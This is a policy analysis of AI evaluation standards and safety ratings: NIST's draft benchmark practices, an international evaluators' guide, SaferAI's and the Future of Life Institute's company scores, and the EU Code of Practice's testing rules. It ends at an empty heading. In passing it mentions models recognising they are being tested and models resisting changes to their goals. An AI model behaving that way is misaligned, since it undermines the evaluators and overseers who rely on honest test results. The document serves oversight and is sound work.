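NIST's draft AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, explains how to choose, run and report an automated benchmark, regardless of who wrote it. It contains no test questions. NIST published the draft as voluntary guidance in January 2026 for technical staff at developers, organisations that use AI, and independent testers.

NIST's draft AI 800-2 has three parts, which follow the order of an evaluator's work. Evaluators first decide what they want to find out and pick a benchmark that measures it, then set up and run the test, and finally analyse and report the results. The draft sets no pass mark. In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), the Box Commons, a small group, urged NIST to address evaluations used for certification.

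NIST's AI 800-3 report proposes a statistical method for estimating how uncertain a score is. NIST tried the method on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks, and found it was often more precise than current techniques. In August 2026, NIST released a draft four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this method with "one-size-fits-all tests". In November, NIST released a draft on uplift studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until February 22, 2027.

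### What the international network agreed

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) based its guide on the NIST draft. NIST belongs to the network and has said that the network's early consensus reflects much of NIST's own work, so the two documents are not independent endorsements of the same methods.

NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators comparing models to mark all answers by the same criteria, but it doesn't always require the same prompts. Evaluators should keep a prompt constant if they want to know how models respond to it, but adapt it to each model if they want to know the most each can do, because a prompt that suits one model may understate another's abilities. AILuminate gives every model the same prompts, so it is better at comparing chatbots than at finding the worst output each can produce.

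For elicitation, the network recommends exploring with two to five questions before tuning begins. Its rule of thumb is to keep 20–30% of the questions for the final score, which leaves few on a small benchmark. With 200 questions, about 50 would remain, and a model that got half of them right would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Evaluators should also record the settings they tried and discarded, so that others can judge whether the final test was fair.

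When a language model judges the answers, the network wants evaluators to compare the model's judgments with human ones on a representative sample. It also wants them to keep full logs of the tested model's answers and the judging model's decisions, state whether safeguards were on, and report any sign that the tested model recognised it was being tested.

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute explains why reports need a margin of error. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its expected score on similar questions is 74% to 89%, so a rival that answers 87 correctly is not clearly better. If the two models answered different sets of questions, each set would need just over 600 questions before a four-point gap was unlikely to be due to chance. The institute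 also wants evaluators to disclose any relationship with the developer.

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement, most of them uncontroversial, such as setting clear objectives and making headline findings easy to understand. It leaves five questions open, including the more basic one of whether evaluations should start from a risk model, an account of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. Without a risk model, evaluators can follow every other recommendation and still produce a precise score that has no clear bearing on safety.

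The guide also leaves out red-teaming, safeguard tests, propensity tests and uplift studies. OpenAI relied on several of these methods to decide whether it could release Astra. For most of the specifics of testing agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, the guide refers readers elsewhere. After a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, the network planned to give agents particular attention next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

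### ISO/IEC work on testing

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develop AI standards through a joint committee, including the 42119 series on AI testing. Part 2, an overview published in 2025, applies existing software-testing standards to AI systems. It is a technical specification, a type of document that ISO uses for subjects still under development. Part 7, on red-teaming, was unfinished when Part 2 came out, as was Part 8, on assessing generative AI systems that answer text prompts with text.

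A better-known ISO/IEC standard, 42001, covers how an organisation manages its AI work, and auditors already certify companies against it. The certificate covers the company's processes, not how any particular model behaved. A NIST report lists methods and metrics for testing AI among the areas that urgently need standards.

### What each standard can certify

A standard can support a claim about a model if it sets the test questions, but only a claim about the test if it sets the method. China's standard is between the two because it sets the topics and the pass mark but not the questions.

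| Standard | What it fixes | What it leaves open | What a good result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Questions, judge and grades | How much violation is acceptable for a given use | This version of the model gave few violating answers, usually relative to the reference |
| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | Topics, minimum numbers of questions and pass mark | Wording and difficulty of questions | The provider reported enough clean answers on its own test |
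| NIST AI 800-2 and the NAAIMES guide | How to run and report a test | Questions and thresholds | The evaluator followed sound methods |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages its AI work | Particular tests and results | An auditor approved the company's processes |

Two evaluators could follow NIST's practices but choose different benchmarks and reach opposite conclusions about the same model. A regulator that wants to approve or reject models therefore needs both kinds of standard and a threshold. AILuminate's grades could serve as thresholds, but a law that required a grade of "Good" would become stricter whenever small open models improved, without any decision by the regulator.

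### Hidden questions

Test questions that developers can read may end up in their models' training data, deliberately or by accident. Such contamination is one reason benchmarks become less useful over time. ISED's article recommends withholding a large share of a test set, because developers can also use published questions to generate similar ones for training. The US government keeps some of its tests classified. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text.

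Hidden prompts can also reveal whether a model was trained on the practice prompts. AILuminate's practice set and hidden official set are random halves of the same collection, so a model should do about equally well on both. If it gave violating answers to 1% of the practice prompts and 2% of the official ones, the gap would be more than six times the typical sampling error, and training on the practice set would be the obvious explanation.

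This check is better at detecting whether a model has memorised prompts than whether it has learned the prompt writers' style. The same three suppliers wrote both sets, for the same two kinds of user. A developer could train a model to recognise the suppliers' style, and the model would improve equally on both sets but less on requests from real users. MLCommons would need prompts from a new source to detect this.

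The main argument against keeping test questions secret is that outsiders cannot judge their quality. AILuminate's random split between practice and official prompts largely addresses this. If reviewers read 1,200 practice prompts chosen at random and found 5% unrealistic or ambiguous, they could expect roughly 4–6% of the official prompts to have the same problems.

The secret judge is a bigger obstacle to trust. Ghosh and colleagues report that its errors are the largest source of uncertainty they have observed, and that the resulting range can span several grades. An independent body could test the judge on fresh answers labelled by people and publish its error rates for each hazard, without revealing how it works. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) provides a different outside check by scoring benchmarks, including AILuminate, on how well they guard against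 known failures that can mislead users.

Using the hidden prompts also makes them less secret. When MLCommons tests a model through the developer's own online service, the prompts pass through the developer's computers, so they may no longer be secret from the developer even though the public still can't see them. Ghosh and colleagues list this among the ways the benchmark could fail. Spare prompts help only until MLCommons uses them. Running the test on computers outside the developer's control would solve the problem, but the developer would have to hand over the model's weights, which companies with closed models guard closely.

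## How rating schemes weight their items

In China's standard and in AILuminate, the number of questions on a risk determines how much that risk counts. SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how companies manage AI risks, instead publishes a weight for each of its 65 criteria. Each criterion is a practice that a company should promise in writing, such as hiring external auditors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) used these criteria to score the safety frameworks of 12 companies.

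### Criteria from older industries

The criteria come from an earlier SaferAI paper, which adapts practices from nuclear power, aviation and banking to AI. They fall into four dimensions, each worth 25% of the total:

- Risk identification: whether the company covers the known risks, looks for unknown ones, and works out step by step how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation: whether it sets a risk tolerance (the most risk it will accept) and turns this into measurable thresholds. Ideally the thresholds come in pairs, so that a given level of capability requires a given strength of safeguard.
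- Risk treatment: whether it specifies its security, its safeguards against misuse and its protections against loss of control, and keeps checking that they work.
- Risk governance: who makes the decisions, who can challenge them, and who audits the company.

There is a good case for borrowing from older industries. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) notes that company frameworks often do not explain why a threshold was set where it was, or how a test result translates into the severity and likelihood of harm. International risk-management standards emphasise justifying such choices. But the older industries developed their practices over decades, partly by learning from accidents, and Stelling and colleagues concede that managing AI risks may require methods that do not exist yet. A low score can therefore mean either that a company ignored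 a well-known practice or that nobody knows how to meet the criterion.

Raters give each criterion one of seven scores: 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. A company gets 0% if its framework does not mention the practice and 50% if it describes a structured approach with important gaps. Wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance, then two more checked all 780 scores. SaferAI published its reasoning for every score, with quotations from the frameworks. It also disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

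### Multiplying the weights

Most criteria belong to a group, which may belong to a larger group, and so on up to the dimension. A criterion's share of the total is its own weight multiplied by the weight of each level above it.

Open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for kinds of risk that the company has not yet listed, accounts for 20% of the risk identification score. The company's internal work makes up 70% of that share, and work by outsiders the other 30%. The internal work is therefore worth 0.20 × 0.70 = 14% of risk identification. Since risk identification is 25% of the total score, the internal work is worth 0.25 × 0.14 = 3.5% of the total. Amazon scored 10% on the internal work, which added 0.35 points to its total.

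| Criterion | Weights, from the dimension down | Share of total | Best score by any company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering the main known risks | 25% × 40% × 50% | 5% | 75% |
| Internal search for unknown risks | 25% × 20% × 70% | 3.5% | 10% |
| Halting development if safeguards fall short | 25% × 65% × 20% | 3.25% | 50% |
| Using external auditors | 25% × 20% × 50% | 2.5% | 90% |
| Leaders' stated commitment to managing risk | 25% × 10% × 33% | 0.8% | 50% |
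| Not interfering with outside evaluators' findings | 25% × 50% × 10% × 15% | 0.2% | 0% |

The last two rows are hard to defend, because what a company's leaders say about risk counts more than four times as much as whether outside evaluators can report freely. SaferAI may not have intended this. The criterion on interference is a small part of a small group, so it ends up with almost no weight even though the weight set at each level looks reasonable. Raters who set weights level by level should multiply them together and check whether they agree with the results.

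Adding levels also reduces the weight of the items at the bottom. An earlier version of the criteria, in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), divided the internal search for unknown risks into method (70%) and expertise (30%), which left expertise with only about 1% of the total weight.

SaferAI gives each company the higher of two scores, instead of their average, for its security and again for its safeguards against misuse. One score rates how well the company describes these measures and shows that they are sufficient, and the other rates its process for having outsiders verify them. None of the 12 companies described external checks strong enough for this rule to raise its score.

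### Low scores and common gaps

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
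| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Best practices combined | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

The median total was 18%. Nine of the 12 companies scored zero on looking for unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10%. All 12 scored below 25% on setting a risk tolerance. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not state what probability of such harm it would accept. No company scored above 10% on numerical targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. The median score for protections against loss of control was 6%.

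Some gaps in governance would be easier to fill. Only Anthropic scored above 25% for having an executive risk officer, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

The bottom row of the table shows what a company would score if it copied the best practice found anywhere for each criterion. The total, 54%, is three times the median. (The paper's abstract gives 51%, which results from using OpenAI's 28% for risk analysis instead of the combined 39%.) By copying one another, companies could reach 75% in governance, where the median is 20%, but only 39% in risk analysis, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out good methods. Regulators could reasonably demand the governance practices now, but better risk analysis may require research first.

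The 54% probably somewhat overestimates what is achievable, because picking the best of 12 scores on every criterion also selects cases where the raters were generous. It is still far from full marks, and even the best score for looking for unknown risks is 10%.

### A panel of reviewers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) relies more on judgement. The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. Its staff collected the evidence, and seven outside experts in AI research and governance graded the companies by domain, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). Not every expert graded every domain.

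Reviewers could weight the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. The institute then averaged their grades for each domain, and averaged the six domains to get the overall score. Because the domains count equally, the four indicators on existential safety together carry as much weight as the ten on information sharing. Those ten include whether the company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. A company that opposes such a ban may lose marks for its opinion, even if it tests its models well.

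Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 (a C+), followed by OpenAI (2.28), Google DeepMind (2.01), Meta (1.32), Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87). xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) failed. The reviewers found that no company had run an uplift study on its flagship model and that almost none had a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations.

Small differences in these scores mean little. Z.ai is one hundredth of a point ahead of Alibaba Cloud, although Alibaba's published letter grade is at least as good in every domain, presumably because the institute averages the exact grades before rounding them to letters. The institute also lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in one place and a C+ in another.

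The two schemes overlap because the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's four dimensions and draws on its evidence for the safety frameworks domain, though the institute's own reviewers do the grading. SaferAI's whole list therefore corresponds to about a sixth of the index, and the other domains cover things SaferAI leaves out, such as benchmark results, lawsuits and technical research. This helps explain why Meta is slightly ahead of Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ranking but well behind in the index. Meta wrote more explicit commitments on risk modelling and monitoring, while Google DeepMind used more phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary".

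Neither scheme rates the safety of a particular product. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned that the index scores do not certify how safely individual models perform.

### Three formulas for a total

Both schemes use arithmetic means, which is a choice with consequences. Call the item scores x₁ to xₙ and their weights w₁ to wₙ, where the weights add up to 1. Three common ways to combine them are:

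weighted arithmetic mean = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

weighted geometric mean = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ

minimum = the lowest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ

Suppose an invented company scores 90 on three equally weighted items and 10 on a fourth, while a rival scores 60 on all four.

| Formula | 90, 90, 90, 10 | 60, 60, 60, 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 70 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 52 | 60 |
| Minimum | 10 | 60 |

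If the weak item is minor, such as how clearly the company describes its committees, 70 seems fair. But if it is security against theft of the model's weights, the 10 could outweigh high scores for the model's safeguards, because a thief could run the model without those safeguards.

With an arithmetic mean, ten extra points on an item add the same amount to the overall score whether the company starts from 10 or 80. With a geometric mean, raising an item from 10 to 20 has the same effect as raising an equally weighted item from 40 to 80, so a company gains most by improving its weakest areas. Under the minimum rule, a company can raise its overall score only by improving its weakest area.

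However, a single zero makes both the geometric mean and the minimum zero. All 12 companies in SaferAI's study scored zero on not interfering with outside evaluators, so either formula, applied to all 65 criteria, would give every company a total of zero. These formulas work better on a few broad scores, such as those for the four dimensions. Another option is to keep the arithmetic mean but set a separate minimum score for the few items where failure could be fatal.

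### When the ranking reverses

The weights can change which company ranks first in SaferAI's ratings. OpenAI leads Anthropic by six points in risk identification and seven in risk analysis. Anthropic leads by three points in risk treatment and 14 in governance. With equal weights, Anthropic's lead in governance puts it one point ahead overall.

| Method | Anthropic | OpenAI | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
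| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 34.3 | 33.3 | Anthropic |
| Arithmetic mean, governance 10%, others 30% each | 31.3 | 32.9 | OpenAI |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 32.4 | 33.0 | OpenAI |
| Minimum | 21 | 28 | OpenAI |

A sensitivity check tests whether a result survives reasonable changes in the assumptions. The simplest one here is to vary the weight of governance, w, and divide the rest equally among the other three dimensions. Anthropic's average on those three is 29.3 and OpenAI's is 32.7, so the scores are equal when

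49w + 29.3(1 − w) = 35w + 32.7(1 − w)

which gives a w of about 19%. If governance counts for less than that, OpenAI leads. It would be hard to argue that 25% is right and 19% is wrong.

If all possible combinations of the four weights are equally likely, Anthropic ranks first in about 57% of them and OpenAI in 43%. Either company can still come first when each weight is kept between 20% and 30%.

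Scoring errors also matter. Each of the two audit criteria is worth 2.5% of the total, so raising the score on one from 25% to 50% adds about 0.6 points. Two such changes in OpenAI's favour would reverse the order, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the line between 25% and 50% is not always clear.

Other parts of the ranking are much less sensitive to the weights. OpenAI beats nine of the companies in all four dimensions, so no set of weights could rank any of them above it. The same is true of Anthropic and G42. A fair summary would be that Anthropic and OpenAI are roughly tied and well ahead of the rest. Raters could publish a range of ranks beside each score, which would take a few minutes with a spreadsheet.

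Anthropic's first place in the Future of Life Institute's index depends less on the weights, because the company leads in five of the six domains. OpenAI would overtake it only if risk assessment, where the two have the same letter grade, had nearly all the weight.

### Weights as value judgements

SaferAI chose its weights according to its own view of what matters, because no experiment can show that governance deserves 25% of a safety score. It answers critics by publishing every weight and score, so anyone who disagrees can calculate a different total. That is a good answer for researchers and regulators, who can run checks like the ones above, but most readers will see only the ranking.

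The institute lets its reviewers decide the weights within each domain, since an expert may see that one failing deserves more weight than a formula would give it. It admits that this makes grades less consistent between reviewers and domains. It also keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a C reflects agreement or a split between an A and an F. SaferAI's weights may be no better, but outsiders can check their effects more easily.

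Raters also change their weights over time. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, scores AI models in six areas under its RiskRubric scheme. The Alliance is cutting the weight of security from 25% to 20% and replacing "Reputation" with "Excessive Agency", which covers whether a system stays within its permitted scope. Judging by the other weights, reputation was worth 5% and its replacement will be worth 16%. The overall score of an unchanged system with 80 in all six old areas and 20 for excessive agency would fall from 80 to about 70. The new item is probably better, given how much models now do as agents, but scores from before and after the change are not comparable.

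### Writing for the score

A company that wants a better score will look for the points that are easiest to earn. OpenAI scored zero on internal audit because its framework does not mention one. Microsoft scored 50% on the same criterion, largely for a sentence saying that its framework is subject to the company's independent internal audit. A similar sentence would add 1.25 points to OpenAI's total, enough to overtake Anthropic, but would not by itself make OpenAI's models safer.

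Stelling and colleagues accept that public ratings may encourage companies to make promises mainly for their reputation, but they also see benefits in the pressure. When one company adopts a practice, its rivals have a harder time calling it impossible, and a written promise gives regulators something to enforce. California, for instance, can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. Giving little credit for phrases like "as appropriate" also reduces the reward for vague promises.

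The panel's discretion makes the index harder to game in this way, since a company cannot calculate how much an extra sentence would raise its score. Companies can still choose what evidence the reviewers see, and only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey in 2026.

### Promises and conduct

SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, covered all of a company's public documents, including research papers and reports on individual models. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* reports that the ratings used a scale up to 5 and that every company was far below the "strong" level, which began above 4. SaferAI later narrowed its evidence to the frameworks, partly because companies that publish more had an advantage, and partly because a research paper may describe something a company did only once.

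A company can score well on a promise and then break it. xAI promised in its framework to share its evaluation results, but in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model. Raters also check only that a commitment exists, so a company can earn points for defining a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch anything dangerous.

Stelling and colleagues reply that companies ought to put these practices in writing, so that others can hold them to account. Scoring the documents also makes it easier to notice when companies weaken them. xAI, for example, lost points for changes it made in August 2025, when it replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments and dropped its promise of external red-teaming for its safeguards. Google DeepMind also lost points. Its framework had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI research as an example of dangerous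 acceleration, but a later version refers only to "historical rates".

The scores go out of date when the documents change. SaferAI assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025, but in February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a version that dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. If Anthropic's score for halting development fell from 50% to 10% as a result, its overall score would drop by 1.3 points, more than its lead over OpenAI.

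The institute does consider conduct. Its reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), had described a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their practices. Even so, the institute depends mostly on public information and has to assume that official company reports are truthful. SaferAI faces the same limit. Without independent audits, neither can reliably tell whether a company with a detailed document is more careful than one with a thin document.

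## The EU Code of Practice on evaluating models

The company frameworks that SaferAI graded are mostly voluntary promises. In the European Union, developers of the most advanced models also have legal duties under Article 55 of the AI Act. They must evaluate their models with methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, but the Act doesn't list specific tests. They must also report serious incidents, protect the models against theft and attack, and assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

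The EU's 2025 Code of Practice gives companies one way to comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments on systemic risk. The nine drafters were independent experts chosen by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces those rules.

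The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Companies that do not sign must show in another way that they comply. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, even for signatories.

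The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the Code's text with a statement from the chairs, who wrote the chapter for about 5–15 companies. However, the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the chairs warned that hundreds of models could exceed that threshold within a few years.

### Four fixed risks and a search for others

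Every company has to assess four risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model makes attacks or accidents easier to cause, or more destructive.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for example by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
- Harmful manipulation: the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

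This list barely overlaps with China's 31 risks.

The company must also look for other systemic risks. It starts from five broad types of risk: those to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chapter's examples include major accidents, the concentration of power, and risks to privacy and non-human welfare. The company then considers where each risk might come from, using lists of 14 capabilities, 10 propensities and 13 circumstances. The capabilities include long-term planning and automating AI research. The propensities include discriminatory bias and resistance to having goals changed. The circumstances include the number of users and how easily someone could remove the safeguards.

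A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through products that use the model. Suppose a company considers whether users could become emotionally dependent on its chatbot. The chapter lists public mental health as an example, but older and smaller models can also make people dependent, so the company could argue that the risk is not specific to advanced models and drop it. That argument would be harder to make if the company had described the risk as dependence caused by the model's unusually strong powers of persuasion.

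Companies have a reason to choose descriptions that rule risks out, since each risk they identify brings more tests and paperwork. They have to describe their search for risks to the AI Office, but the chapter gives no measure of how thorough that search should be. SaferAI gave companies low scores for looking for unknown risks, which suggests that many have done very little of this so far.

The chapter uses no weights. A company may go ahead with a model only if each identified risk and the overall risk are acceptable. The company sets its own thresholds. For each of the four fixed risks, it defines measurable capability tiers, including at least one the model has not reached, and explains how it uses them to decide what is acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation. The chapter gives no numerical values for the tiers or the margin.

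### Rules for tests in place of questions

The chapter contains no test questions. Its third appendix instead sets rules for how companies test, starting with three requirements for scientific rigour.

Internal validity means a result is accurate in the setting where the company ran the test. The chapter's examples of evidence include large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions, and test data kept out of training. Sample size would matter for a test like OpenAI's set of 20 browser flaws. If a model exploited 10 of them, its true success rate on similar flaws could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. A company that padded a test with rewordings of one question would also have trouble defending its result.

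External validity means that a result is a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A company might show this by documenting how the test differs from real conditions, as AISI did for its simulated network. This helps the AI Office judge how cautiously to interpret the result, but it can't show what the model would do in real conditions.

Reproducibility means that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. Evidence of it might include peer review, successful replication by outsiders, or secure release of the test materials to the AI Office.

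The rules on elicitation are more concrete. Testers must at least match the skills of the people likely to misuse the model in the scenario the company is assessing. If the scenario involves criminals who would retrain the model and connect it to hacking tools, the testers must do the same. They must also test the model as it is expected to be used, so a company that plans to sell a coding agent can't test only a chatbot.

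A company would break these rules if it stopped a test while the model was still improving and likely misusers could afford to run the model for longer. However, the chapter gives no figure for how much they can spend.

Companies must also test their safeguards against attacks, including jailbreaks and attempts to remove the safeguards through training. The depth of testing depends on how much the case for release relies on the safeguards. If a model cannot help with a biological weapon even with its safeguards off, light testing may be enough. If refusals and filters are the only reason the company considers the risk acceptable, it needs to test them much harder and consider whether they will keep working.

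Evaluations must include some open-ended testing. The company reports its results to the AI Office with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a software bug ruined 10% of the attempts in a test, five samples would include at least one ruined attempt only 41% of the time, compared with 96% for 30 samples. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it may not know when it needs them.

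As with NIST's draft practices, companies can follow all these rules and still run very different tests, so the AI Office cannot use the scores to rank models.

### What "state of the art" means

Many of the testing duties require methods that are "at least" state of the art. Samwald and colleagues explain that a company will often have to meet this standard unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The chapter's glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology that goes beyond best practice, which it defines as the methods that providers of these models accept as the best available at the time.

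This wording allows the duty to change without a new Code. If a law had required ExploitBench, for example, companies could have kept using it after Astra's perfect score until legislators amended the law. Under the Code, a company would struggle to justify measuring a model's limits with a test the model had already mastered.

A company must also update its report if new developments undermine its earlier tests or make much better methods available. For its most capable models, it must send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions.

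Companies can't be sure which evaluation methods count as state of the art at a given time, because there is no official list. A company has to be able to justify its choice of method if the AI Office asks, but it may find out only after release whether the AI Office agrees. To prove a breach, the AI Office would first have to establish what the state of the art was when the company ran its tests. Large developers can reduce this risk by employing the researchers who invent new methods, but smaller ones will probably copy whatever the leading developers publish.

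A state-of-the-art method can also be poor. Risk modelling, for example, is at an early stage, so a company could use the best method available and still have little idea how large the risk is.

The chairs recommended that the AI Office give continuing guidance and review the chapter regularly, for example every two years. Guidance with examples of acceptable tests would help smaller companies most. But companies might then treat the examples as a checklist, and the AI Office would have to keep replacing them as models improved.

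### An imagined model and the exemption

The Code has lighter rules for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. Suppose a company released a model called Cedar after a full assessment and sent the report to the AI Office. Cedar can serve as a "safe reference model" as long as the company has no reason to think Cedar's risks are unacceptable. The company then wants to release Cedar Mini, a cheaper version, and runs short benchmarks on both models.

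| Benchmark | Cedar | Cedar Mini |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | 74% | 70% |
| Biology and chemistry | 61% | 58% |
| Working autonomously | 52% | 47% |
| Hacking | 44% | 43% |
| Persuasion | 50% | 57% |

The exemption applies to each risk separately. For each one, Cedar Mini's scores on general ability and on the abilities relevant to that risk must be no more than negligibly higher than Cedar's. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen, and know of no difference in the models' abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk. On these scores, Cedar Mini could qualify for every fixed risk except harmful manipulation.

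The company would then need independent external evaluators only for manipulation, though it would still have to assess the other three risks itself. If Cedar Mini had qualified for every identified risk, the company could also have skipped the six-monthly updates and the public summary of its report.

If the benchmark has 200 tasks and the two models' results are independent, the one-point difference in hacking scores has a margin of error of about 10 points, so Cedar Mini could actually be nine points better than Cedar. With 2,000 tasks, the margin of error would fall to about three points. The Code requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for such errors but doesn't define how wide it must be.

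Suppose researchers find a reliable way to make Cedar help with a dangerous pathogen, and Cedar loses its status as a safe reference model. The company then has six months to find another reference model for Cedar Mini or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. It might have to act sooner under other parts of the Code, which require it to update its report when the case for a model's safety weakens.

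Without such an exemption, companies would have to spend scarce expert time on models that add little risk. But benchmarks measure ability, and a smaller model may have weaker safeguards or worse tendencies. The Code considers these differences only if the company knows about them, so a company that never looks for them could still claim the exemption.

Small gains in ability could also add up. The company may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk, but the wording does not clearly prevent an exempted model from becoming the reference for the next one. If each of five models scored two points higher than the one before, the last would be ten points above the original. The AI Office could prevent this by requiring companies to compare every new model with the last fully assessed one.

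Models on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025 can also serve as references, even if they were never fully assessed under the Code. The chairs' examples of the most advanced models at that time were OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Today's frontier models are much more capable, so this rule mainly helps companies that release smaller models.

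### Dropped indicators and a new checklist

Earlier drafts were more specific. The second included key performance indicators (KPIs), which are measurable signs of whether a company is keeping its promises. Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2025), in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, removed them, strengthened the reporting duties instead, and told readers not to expect KPIs in the final version. In their drafting principles, they called for specific measures but warned against unnecessary proxy metrics and stressed the need for rapid updates.

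The drafters had received 336 responses to the second draft. One industry submission, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, called many of the safety commitments "overly prescriptive". Its main example was a requirement for a fixed percentage of engineering hours, which could lock in current methods and discourage automation. Another, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, asked for further cuts. Both are in the German parliament's lobby register, but neither names its author, so readers cannot tell which companies' interests they represent.

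| Request in the submissions | Final chapter |
|---|---|
| Drop the fixed percentage of engineering hours | No percentage, only "adequate" staff and budgets |
| Make external assessment optional | Required, with exceptions |
| Remove harmful manipulation from the required risks | Still one of the four |
| Remove credentials such as a PhD for internal evaluators | Kept as examples, along with equivalent experience |
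| Test only in languages the company claims to support | No rule on languages |
| Stop requiring companies to track near misses | Companies still have to consider them |

The final text has fewer numbers, as the companies wanted, but still covers most of the subjects they wanted to remove. The two submissions may not have caused any of these changes, since the drafters also received hundreds of others.

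The objection to counting engineering hours was sound, because a company could meet the target with slow or pointless work. But removing all KPIs left inspectors without numbers they could check quickly, and a company can argue at length about what is "adequate". The chapter still sets fixed deadlines for reporting incidents. For example, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once it knows that its model was involved, and two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

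The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, interprets Commitment 8, a broad duty concerning who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It gives priorities for all three of the commitment's measures and "a detailed checklist" for Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification. That measure requires companies to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate.

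These duties suit a checklist because an inspector can verify many of them from an organisation chart and meeting minutes. One way to satisfy the measure involves a senior risk executive who does not also run research or product development. The Commission could write a similar list for internal validity, covering sample sizes, repeated runs and the separation of test data from training data. External validity would be much harder to reduce to a list because it depends on how well each test represents a particular danger.

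### Enforcement since August 2026

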